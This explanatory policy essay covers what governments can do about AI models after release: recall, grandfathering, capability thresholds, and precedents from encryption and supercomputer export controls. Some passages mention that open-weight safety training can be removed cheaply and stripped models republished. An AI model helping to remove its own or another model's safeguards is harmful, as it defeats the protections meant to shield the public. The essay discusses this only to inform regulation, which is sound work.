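# Restricting AI systems after release: grandfathering, recall and the setting of capability thresholds

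## What can still be done about an AI system after its release?

Governments usually write rules for a technology after people have begun to use it. Encryption software, fast computers, polluting power plants and firearms had all spread before lawmakers tightened the rules on them, so lawmakers had to decide what to do about those already in use. The same problem arose for AI models in 2025 and 2026.

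A *retroactive restriction* is a new limit on a product or system that someone lawfully released before the limit existed. For example, an order in June might forbid a company from continuing to offer a model it launched in May. The effect such an order can have depends mostly on who holds a copy of the model.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

The core of an AI model is a very large file of numbers, its *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Setting these numbers through training costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and everyone else has to go through somebody who has it.

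A *hosted model* runs on its provider's or a partner's servers, so the provider can change or end access. Users of Anthropic's Claude, for example, send text over the internet and get text back, but they don't receive the model's weights. An *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone can download, copy and modify. Most developers of these models don't publish the training code or data, although people often call the models open source.

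Some arrangements fall between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the file. A developer can also restrict downloads to approved users, or open access in stages, as the Chinese developer Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI broadened hosted access, and finally it published the full weights. The order matters because a provider can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but cannot make the model hosted-only again afterwards.

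A company also keeps control of a hosted model only if nobody steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### What each measure reaches

The table lists six kinds of measure that can still be taken after release, roughly from strongest to weakest. The middle column covers cases such as a restricted download, where the developer knows who has the weights.

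| Measure | Hosted model | Weights held by a few known parties | Weights downloaded by thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the model off | Works for all users at once | Works if every holder complies | Does not work |
| Limiting who may use it | Works, by account, identity or country | Works by contract, until someone leaks the file | Works only on services that still host the model |
| Updating its safeguards | Works for all users at once | Works if the holders install the update | Reaches only those who choose to install it |
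| Removing weights from download sites | Irrelevant, unless a stolen copy appears | Useful against a leak, if quick | Deters casual users; existing copies remain |
| Banning hosting or commercial use | Works | Works; the holders are known | Reaches businesses that obey the law |
| Punishing misuse | Works, with usage logs as evidence | Works, with a short list of suspects | Possible, but investigators may be unable to trace the user |

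Switching off, limiting users and updating safeguards work on a hosted model because every request passes through machines that the provider controls. These measures can take effect very quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for all customers in response to a US government directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists subtler measures available to a host, including watching for unusual activity, capping the rate of requests, revoking single accounts and investigating abuse. None of these measures can be used on a downloaded copy. The copy can run on a computer with no internet connection, and its developer may never learn that it exists.

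A downloaded model does come with some safeguards, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and that training is part of the weights. But anyone who has the weights can undo it with further training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, and careful users will probably install it, but the people it is meant to stop have no reason to.

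When a few known parties hold the model, much depends on whether they can be trusted. A contract can require each holder to delete the file on request, and a government can send inspectors. But if even one holder keeps a copy and posts it online, these measures fail and the model moves permanently to the table's right-hand column.

Once people have downloaded a model, Bengio and colleagues see no way to recall all the existing copies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers publish code and models, can take a model down. This makes it harder to find and significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but motivated people can still get it from someone who stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

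Microsoft has at least twice withdrawn an AI system after users had already copied it. In 2024 its researchers released a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test*, several people had downloaded the model in those hours and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech system, and on 5 September it announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose (Microsoft, 2025). Users had already posted backups.

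The deletions still had an effect, because anyone who wanted WizardLM 2 afterwards had to find a stranger's upload, trust that nobody had tampered with it, and do without corrections from its developers. Release is therefore irreversible only to a degree. Copies persist, but developers and governments can still end convenient access, official support and lawful business use.

Lawful business use may be the most important of these for the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the biggest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Many users therefore depend on a company to run the model for them, and a ban on hosting would reach that company. A ban on commercial use would reach firms that have auditors, customers and something to lose, but not a criminal group with its own servers or a host in a country without the ban. *The 2026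 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as an area of shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can recall the weights.

The difficulty of running a large model also protects less than one might hope. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards once and publish the result, after which people with no such skill can simply download it. They add that when users modify a model and upload it again, the original restrictions on its use do not reliably travel with it. (Whether governments should ban open weights altogether is a separate dispute, in which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes the view that restricting access may undermine safety.)

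Punishing misuse remains possible in all three columns, because it targets a person rather than the software, but that person can be hard to find. A hosting company can record who asked for what, while a model run on a private machine may leave no such record. Developers can hide identifying patterns in a model's weights or output, which helps investigators trace a copy or a text to its source, but Tse and colleagues concede that people can defeat these marks with some effort. It is also unsettled who should be held responsible when one person publishes a model, another alters it and a third misuses it. Punishment also comes after the harm, which may be tolerable for fraud but is plainly not enough for a biological attack.

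*Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, distinguishes between withdrawal and recall. A *withdrawal* aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a *recall* aims to get a system back from those who already have it, take it out of service or disable it. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request either measure from the provider of a general-purpose model. The developer of an open-weight model could comply with a withdrawal request by closing its download page, but could do little in response to a recall request beyond asking users to delete their copies.

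### Three legal choices for existing systems

Apart from what it can do technically, a government has to decide what its law will require of existing products. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, sets out a range of options for any change of rules, from exempting earlier investments, through delayed or partial application, to complete and immediate application. For AI systems, the main choices are full exemption, a grace period, or immediate application.

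Exempting products that existed before a rule from all or part of that rule is called *grandfathering*. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) uses the example of a factory to explain why this can be sensible. Five years ago the factory's owner installed a smoke scrubber that met the rules of the time, and a better and cheaper scrubber has since come out. A new factory should install the new one. The existing factory would have to pay to buy and fit a replacement, and the public would benefit only from the additional smoke removed, since the old scrubber already removes some. If that benefit is worth less than the cost of replacement, the owner should keep the old scrubber.

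Shavell limits the argument to durable precautions. A firm can quickly change how often it inspects a tank for leaks, so its past practice gives it no claim to an exemption. By the same reasoning, the developer of a hosted model might have a case against a rule that forced it to repeat an expensive training run, but only a weak case against having to monitor its users from now on.

The AI Act uses all three choices in *Article 111*:

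- Full exemption covers most "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Systems on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply stay outside them unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The European Parliament gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products as safety components.
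- A grace period covers general-purpose models. Providers who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet their obligations.
- Immediate application covers the practices that the Act forbids outright, for which Article 111 gives older systems no exemption. According to the consolidated text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and several new ones since 2 December 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law with a summary, the additions include a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material.

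The new prohibitions apply immediately in the sense that they cover old and new systems from the same date. Providers still had about four months' notice, because the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The *cut-off date* separates exempt products from regulated ones. For the grace period on general-purpose models, it is 2 August 2025, and only models released before that day got two more years to comply. A cut-off date known in advance can prompt *anticipatory release*, which means releasing, buying or stockpiling a product early because one expects a restriction. For example, a developer might move a launch from September to July to get ahead of an August cut-off.

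None of the three choices has to be retroactive in the strict sense. An order to stop serving a model next week does not make last month's service unlawful. Kaplow thinks lawyers have made too much of this distinction. He gives the example of an investment that pays out evenly over thirty years. A rule change after the first year still affects twenty-nine years of returns, even if it applies only to the future. A company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would see a ban on future use in much the same way.

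A legislature may apply a prohibition to every existing model at once, including those with open weights. Businesses will mostly obey, but private copies of the open-weight models will go on running much as if the law had exempted them.

### The level at which control should begin

If some releases are permanent, a government has to do more of its work before release. The central question is how that permanence should affect the capability level at which control begins.

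Such a level is usually expressed as a *capability threshold*, the measured ability at which extra controls on a model begin to apply. For instance, a developer might decide that any model that could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards before release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out such help through testing.

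A model's ability is hard to measure, so lawmakers have often relied on the amount of computation used to train it instead. A *compute threshold* is the number of training operations above which a rule applies. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. Toh and Jain note that the link between computation and ability changes as training methods become more efficient.

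Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds may need to be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If a provider has misjudged a hosted model, it can stop the harm once it notices, but harm from a downloaded model can continue for as long as anyone finds the model useful. An open-weight release also reaches every kind of user at once, so evaluators have to judge the model by the most harmful version a capable group could produce with further training.

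The case for restricting a new AI system is weaker if its capabilities don't exceed the *availability floor*, the capability of the best system that is already freely available and that nobody can withdraw. Suppose a free, widely copied model can already find a certain kind of software flaw. Keeping a new model from the public because it finds the same flaws would deprive honest users of a useful tool but barely hinder attackers. The new model's *marginal risk*, the risk its release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, would be close to zero unless it were also faster, cheaper or better at something else.

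Bengio and colleagues point out that when developers compare each release with the floor, small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each increase looks acceptable. An open-weight model slightly more capable than the current floor adds little risk and passes the test. It then becomes the new floor for the next developer's model.

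## What happened when governments tried to control encryption that had already spread?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in practice a long secret number, can read it. For most of the twentieth century governments were its main users, and US law classed encryption software as a munition. Exporting it required a licence from the State Department, which rarely granted one for methods the government couldn't easily break. At home, Americans could write, sell and use whatever encryption they liked. So when personal computers made strong encryption available to ordinary people, the export rules were the government's main means of controlling it.

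### PGP and Senate Bill 266

US Senator Joseph Biden introduced *Senate Bill 266* (1991), an anti-terrorism bill, on 24 January 1991, according to the index of the Congressional Record. One short section of the bill expressed the "sense of Congress" that communications companies and equipment makers should build their systems so that the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law authorised it.

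Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, was then writing an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. It used public-key cryptography, in which each user has a public key and a matching secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the secret key can decrypt it, so strangers can write to each other privately without first meeting to exchange a key.

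The bill made Zimmermann hurry to publish PGP before such software became illegal, which he described in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) as "a race against time". *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996) adds that he gave the program away so that it would spread widely, "to inoculate the body politic". Brookings' *How Joe Biden accidentally helped us all e-mail in private* quotes him as saying "we knew we had to change the facts on the ground".

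The bill would not have made PGP illegal. Its "sense of Congress" provision was not binding and, according to the official explanation, would not amend the wiretap laws or expand anyone's surveillance authority. Zimmermann knew this, and told the senators in 1996 that he had worried about what would follow if the resolution became real law. It never did. Civil liberties groups objected, and the provision was dropped shortly after PGP came out, but it had already prompted a hurried release that nobody could undo.

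PGP would probably have appeared without the bill, since Zimmermann had written part of the code in 1986. But Brookings reports that he set aside half-formed plans to build a business around it. The bill may have affected PGP's price as much as its release date, and a free program spreads faster than one people have to buy.

Zimmermann (2001) recounts in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he released PGP on 5 June 1991 by sending it to two friends. One posted it on Peacenet, an internet service used by political activists around the world. The other posted it on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, and marked the posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann believed that the label controlled where the posting went, but it was only advisory, and Usenet carried the program abroad like any other posting.

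Zimmermann's accounts differ a little in emphasis. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), he wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world but couldn't say so at the time, because doing so would have helped a prosecutor prove intent. His statements from the early 1990s should be read with that in mind.

RSA Data Security, which held rights to the patents that PGP relied on, pressed online services and universities to delete their copies of the program, with little effect. Volunteers abroad were already improving it. By September 1992 they and Zimmermann had produced a second version that ran on several kinds of computer in about ten languages.

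### The investigation and the printed book

US Customs began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann soon after that second version appeared. Arthur reported in The Independent that unlicensed export carried a maximum penalty of 51 months in prison. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996. They gave no reasons and warned against reading any change of policy into the decision, according to the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

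Zimmermann thinks the investigation mostly publicised his program by giving it a "forbidden" flavour. He is hardly a neutral witness, but nothing suggests that the case reduced the number of copies. It did frighten people, however. Zimmermann left the name of one volunteer, Hal Finney, out of his 1994 preface and later explained in a note that this was because Finney lived within easy reach of US prosecutors.

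The export rules covered software on a disk or a network, but the government was reluctant to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. The State Department had cleared Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had source code printed in the back. When the engineer Philip Karn asked to export the same code on a floppy disk, the department refused, and Karn sued. He later gave Congress the details of the case in *Prepared Statement of Philip R. Karn, Jr* (Karn, 1997).

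The export rules did not cover printed source code, and Zimmermann deliberately used this gap. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book that readers could scan back into a computer. Two years later, the company he had founded, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., did the same with PGP 5, and cited the regulation that created the gap in its licence. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how a Norwegian activist, Ståle Schumacher, and others bought the 12 volumes, about 6,000 pages of code, and carried them to Norway to scan.

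According to the IEEE's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*, the scanned source code went up on a University of Oslo website in August 1997, about two months after the books went on sale. An illegal copy had reached a server in the Netherlands well before that, so by then the export rule delayed only the people who were trying to obey it.

### The Clipper chip

The government also offered an alternative. In April 1993, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* announced a voluntary programme built around an encryption chip for telephones, which became known as the Clipper chip. Its encryption was considerably stronger than what companies could normally export, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key.

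Matt Blaze, a cryptographer then at AT&T, explains the mechanism in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. At the start of each call, the device sent a copy of that call's key, encrypted with a key the government knew. An investigator with a wiretap could decrypt the copy and use it to decrypt the call, however strong the encryption was. This arrangement is called *key escrow*.

Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, so the government tried to create a market by buying them itself. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993) directed the Attorney General to buy the phones with money from seized criminal assets.

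In 1992, AT&T began selling a telephone encryption device that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a widely used method with a 56-bit key. According to Blaze's *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the company quickly recalled those units after the Clipper chip was announced and later sold a version with the new chip. The device was a physical object with a single manufacturer, which was willing to cooperate. Nobody could recall PGP, encryption software that was spreading in the same years.

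The replacement sold badly because its high price and the escrow feature put buyers off. The government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. In 1994 Blaze described a flaw that let a user send a false version of the escrowed key, which other Clipper devices would accept but investigators could not use.

### Key limits of 40 and 56 bits

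Export licensing had more effect on ordinary software. From 1992 the government quickly approved mass-market programs if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and an attacker who knows nothing else has to try them one by one.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, showed what such limits were worth. It built a machine for under $250,000 that tested about 88 billion DES keys a second, and the machine found the key to a public challenge message in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. At that speed, a complete search would take roughly as long as this:

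| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^20 years |

The result did not surprise specialists. Zimmermann had told senators in 1996 about a design by Michael Wiener, an engineer at Northern Telecom, for a $1 million machine with 57,000 chips that could try every 56-bit key in 7 hours. Wiener estimated that a $100 million machine would take two minutes. A 40-bit key could be broken without special hardware. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke one in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations at Berkeley.

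Companies responded by making two versions of their products. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with effectively 40-bit keys to everyone else. Many Americans used the weaker version too, because it was less trouble to download. The foreign version of Lotus Notes used 64-bit keys, but Lotus encrypted 24 of those bits so that the US National Security Agency (NSA) could read them. The agency then had only 40 bits left to search.

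### The National Research Council's report

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study encryption policy as a whole. The council's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, is the most careful assessment from that time, partly because most members of the committee held security clearances and heard the classified arguments. The committee concluded that the policy could reasonably be debated without classified information, and that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harm to police and intelligence work.

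The committee opposed any ban on encryption inside the United States and wanted 56-bit DES to be easily exportable. It recommended relaxing export controls step by step rather than ending them, because they still had some value to intelligence agencies. It also found that the controls reduced the supply of strong encryption at home, because many companies preferred to make one product for the whole world and so made one weak enough to export.

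### Bernstein and the end of the limits

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. Officials told him he would need an export licence, and in 1995 he sued with EFF's support. EFF has published the declaration that Zimmermann filed in the case.

The suit, later called *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, rested on the claim that source code is speech. Bernstein argued that cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other precisely, so requiring them to get permission before publishing it is a prior restraint, which the US Constitution almost never allows. A district judge agreed, and so did an appeals panel in May 1999, by two votes to one.

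*Bernstein* had a limited legal effect, although people often cite it as the case that ended the controls. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion a few months later to rehear the case with more judges. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the suit ended in 2003 without a final ruling. The case surely added to the pressure for change. Developers and lawyers have since applied the argument made in *Bernstein* to model weights, although nobody can read a file of weights the way a cryptographer reads code.

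Congress contributed little. The House Judiciary Committee recommended a bill to relax the controls in *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997), but as Blaze notes, Congress enacted no cryptography law in the 1990s. The executive branch relaxed its own rules, in three steps:

- In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the government to recover keys.
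- In September 1998, two months after EFF's demonstration, the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products. It also let banks and some other industries receive stronger ones.
- In January 2000 it allowed retail products with keys of any length to go to most countries after a one-time review, and largely freed source code that was already public.

The US government relaxed its export limit to 56 bits only when 56-bit encryption was no longer safe. Zimmermann predicted this in 1996, when he called the export of full 56-bit DES "a day late and a dollar short".

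### Export-grade encryption fifteen years later

The weakened encryption outlasted the rules that had produced it. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s engineers added deliberately weak "export" methods so that American servers could connect to browsers abroad. After 2000 hardly anyone needed these methods. But removing them might cut off a customer who still relied on them, and keeping them seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer requested them. So server software went on supporting them, often by default.

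In March 2015 researchers from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft Research and elsewhere published an attack called FREAK. A bug in several major browsers let an attacker who controlled the network between a user and a website make both sides fall back to an export-grade 512-bit RSA key, break the key and read the traffic. Public-key methods such as RSA need much longer keys than symmetric ciphers for the same strength, because attackers have shortcuts far faster than trying every key. By 2015 breaking a 512-bit RSA key took about seven and a half hours and $100 of rented computing.

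A University of Michigan scan found that 36.7% of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted would still accept the export-grade key. Among the million most popular domains the figure was 9.6%, and the NSA's website was one of the sites affected.

Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues reported a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It exploited the export version of a different method for agreeing on keys and worked against 8.4% of the top million domains. Many servers shared the same underlying number, so after a week of calculations on that number, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute.

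These percentages count servers that would have accepted a weak key, not people whose traffic anyone read. Browser makers also issued fixes quickly. But although the 1990s policy was aimed at foreigners' communications, the risk in 2015 fell on anyone with an unpatched browser, including Americans. Officials could have ended the 40-bit limit on a particular day, but they could not undo the millions of separate decisions to build it into software.

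### The UK's order to Apple

The British case involves a hosted service. In December 2022 Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting that encrypts most of what users store in iCloud, including backups and photos, with keys stored only on their own devices. Without ADP, Apple keeps the keys for that data and can decrypt it when it receives a warrant.

In January 2025 the UK government reportedly sent Apple a *technical capability notice*, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. According to an account quoted in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026), the order covered users worldwide. The following month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection (ADP) to new users in the UK. Apple had not built a new way into the encrypted data, but The Record's *Apple launches new legal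 challenge against UK over iCloud access* suggests that withdrawing ADP effectively amounted to compliance.

People in Britain who had not turned on Advanced Data Protection (ADP) by February 2025 could no longer do so, and Apple holds the keys to their backups. Users who had already turned it on still have it. Apple says it cannot disable ADP for them automatically and will give them a period of time to turn it off themselves if they want to keep their iCloud accounts.

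This amounts to grandfathering, though no lawmaker chose it. It also shows that a host may not control every part of its service. Apple runs the servers and can close an account, but it can't unlock data whose keys are on a customer's phone. Its remaining option is to threaten to lock people out, and Tsai wonders whether it will ever follow through. Apple had set no deadline as of 21 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), so existing users had kept the feature for 21 months after the withdrawal.

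The legal dispute is unfinished. The government reportedly withdrew the first notice and issued a second that covers only UK users. Apple's first case ended after the government revised the order, but Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that Apple still could not offer ADP in the UK. Apple filed a new challenge in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026 the UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice", according to Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026). The judges rejected the argument that confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. They have not decided whether the notice was lawful and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government maintains that the notice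 only requires Apple to keep an ability it has used to help the police for years. Apple welcomed the disclosure, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026).

### Did the controls fail?

The usual conclusion from the 1990s is that controlling encryption was hopeless, and Zimmermann compared it to trying to legislate the tides. This is basically right for people who were determined to have strong encryption. From June 1991, anyone with a computer and a modem could get a free encryption program, and neither a criminal investigation nor a government-backed alternative changed that.

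But the controls may have had the more modest aim of keeping strong encryption out of the software most people used. Intelligence agencies that collect communications in bulk care less about the few people who seek out encryption than about what everyone else's software does by default. PGP had little effect on those defaults. Zimmermann could fairly call it the worldwide standard for email encryption, but most people never encrypted their email. They used browsers and office programs whose makers wanted to export them and so had to comply with the controls.

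On this view, the controls gained the government about eight years, from the 40-bit arrangement of 1992 to the rules of January 2000. The National Research Council's findings support this, because its members saw companies weakening even their domestic products. The NSA's early concern about PGP supports it too. Robert Morris, a retired NSA scientist, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had worried less about the program than about its published source code, which would teach many people to write strong encryption. An agency with that concern is trying to slow the spread of a skill, and may consider a delay of a few years a success.

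It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the export controls. Firefox users didn't load more than half of their web pages over encrypted connections until around the start of 2017, long after the controls had ended. Website owners had to pay for certificates and configure their servers, and many saw no reason to bother until free certificates arrived in 2015. The controls can't explain the delay in those later years, so they probably don't explain all of the earlier delay either.

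There is no public measure of what the agencies gained, but the harms are easier to see. American companies maintained two versions of their products, honest users got the weak one, and some of that weakness was still in place in 2015. Criminals who cared enough could use PGP throughout. The controls delayed strong encryption for the public, probably by years, but did little about the terrorists and drug dealers whom officials cited to defend the policy in the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994).

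The British order may turn out the same way. A careful criminal can encrypt files with other software before uploading them. Most people will accept iCloud's default settings, including most careless criminals, who may be the ones the police have in mind.

### How far encryption resembles model weights

An open-weight model is as hard to recall as PGP was, for the same reasons. A "US only" label did little to limit PGP's spread and would do about as little to limit a model's. Other developers can also study and build on a published model, as they could with PGP's source code.

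However, encryption software takes far fewer resources to produce than a leading AI model. Zimmermann wrote PGP from published research, missing five mortgage payments to do it, and he was probably right to say that other people could and would have done the same. Few organisations have the money and data centres to train a leading AI model, and a government can find them beforehand. Control before release is therefore much more practical for the largest models than it was for encryption, at least until the cost of matching them falls.

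AI models are also harder to run than PGP. The first version of PGP worked on an ordinary PC under MS-DOS. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and needs several hundred gigabytes of fast memory, so most people who want the full model depend on a hosting company that regulators can reach. (Exporting R1 as a printed book, as was done with PGP, would also be impractical. At 5,000 numbers to a page, it would fill about 134 million pages, against 6,000 for PGP 5.) But smaller models run on laptops, which makes them much more like PGP.

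The biggest difference between encryption and AI models may be what they are used for. Encryption mainly protects whoever uses it, although ransomware gangs also use it to lock their victims' files, and it hides evidence from the police. Restricting it therefore left millions of people less safe in order to keep some targets' messages readable. AI models vary much more in how useful they are for defense. A model that finds flaws in software helps the people who fix them as well as the people who exploit them, and withholding it could repeat the mistake of the 40-bit limit. Detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous has far less defensive value, and the public would lose little by going without it.

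PGP email encryption was of little use to someone whose friends didn't have it, which is one reason control over default products so strongly influenced how most people communicated. An AI model, by contrast, is fully useful to one person working alone. Keeping a capability out of popular apps might reduce casual misuse, as browsers with weak encryption kept casual users' traffic readable, but it would do little to stop someone who has downloaded the weights.

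## Why did export limits on fast computers have to be raised again and again?

In the same decade the US government also limited exports of fast computers. Weapons designers and code-breakers wanted these machines, most of which were made by American or Japanese companies. Computers above a certain speed needed an export licence, and the government raised that speed seven times between 1994 and 2002. This is the closest precedent for the compute thresholds in AI law, although those are based on the number of operations used to train a model rather than the speed of a machine.

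Until the mid-1980s an American company needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. By then manufacturers around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped controlling the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. Supercomputers were easier to keep track of. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control them jointly, and for seven years officials worked from a list of the ten or so fastest models. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, recounts this history.

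### The measure and the limits

In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a number, each computer's speed in *millions of theoretical operations per second*, or MTOPS. An operation is a single step, such as adding two numbers. The formula takes the rate at which each part of the machine can perform operations, adjusts it for how many bits the part handles at a time, and combines the results into one figure. Officials could calculate the figure from a description of the hardware, without running any program. But this is only a theoretical speed, and two machines with the same figure may take very different times to finish the same job.

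The table shows the main limits, most of which appear in a history for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The first two figures defined a supercomputer for export purposes. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by how much they worried it, and the later figures are for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. (From late 2000 the same limit covered military buyers.)

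| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | – |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Altogether the limit rose almost a thousandfold. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limit exporters would have needed a licence to ship many of them to an office in Shanghai.

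When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the export limit because the company's workstations had already passed it. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and suggested indexing them. The government never adopted an automatic index for computers, though a 2025 US rule on AI model weights tied its limit to the best published models.

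### A limit between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues wanted to set the limit by a method that other people could check and repeat. They started from three conditions for having a limit at all. Some important military problems must require a fast computer, some hostile country must be able to work on those problems, and officials must be able to keep track of the computers. The limit has no purpose if either of the first two conditions fails, and it doesn't work if the third fails.

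These conditions set two bounds on the limit. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest machines that a hostile country can get despite export controls, by building them or by buying American ones through resellers. A limit below this level burdens exporters and stops almost no one. The upper bound is the lowest speed that an important military use requires, counting only uses that need more than the lower bound. If the limit is higher than this, the country can buy machines fast enough for that use. For example, engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 1995 so many untraceable machines were faster than this that no limit could have denied anyone the computing power for a similar design.

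The team estimated the lower bound by looking at what makes a computer hard to track. A vendor can easily track a dozen machines, but companies' estimates of the number at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand. A machine that fits in an ordinary office is easy to move, while one that needs liquid cooling and its own power supply tends to stay where the vendor installed it. Sales through dealers make tracking harder because no single company follows the machine from the factory to the user. A low price also makes tracking harder. Many university departments could spend up to about half a million dollars without outside approval, so machines cheaper than that sold in much larger numbers.

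The most troublesome factor may have been how easily the computers could be upgraded. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of its PowerChallenge for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A customer could buy a small machine of this type that needed no licence, then switch it off, add processor boards and restart it as a large one, possibly without the vendor ever finding out.

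Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a machine becomes uncontrollable two years after it goes on sale, when many are in use and people have begun to resell them. They conceded that one year might be more accurate for some models. Under the two-year assumption, the fastest uncontrollable machines in mid-1995 ran at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

Foreign computer makers had little effect on this figure. India had started building its own parallel computers partly because its one Cray came with safeguards that kept Indian scientists from using it. Russia and China had similar projects. But all three countries increasingly used Western chips, and few if any of their machines could match the best American workstations.

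A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work on one problem over a network, and nobody can control it because all its parts are on general sale. Goodman and colleagues still left clusters out of the lower bound because the networks of the time were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a single large machine. Clusters therefore did well on jobs that split into independent pieces, but badly on jobs such as weather prediction, whose parts constantly exchange data.

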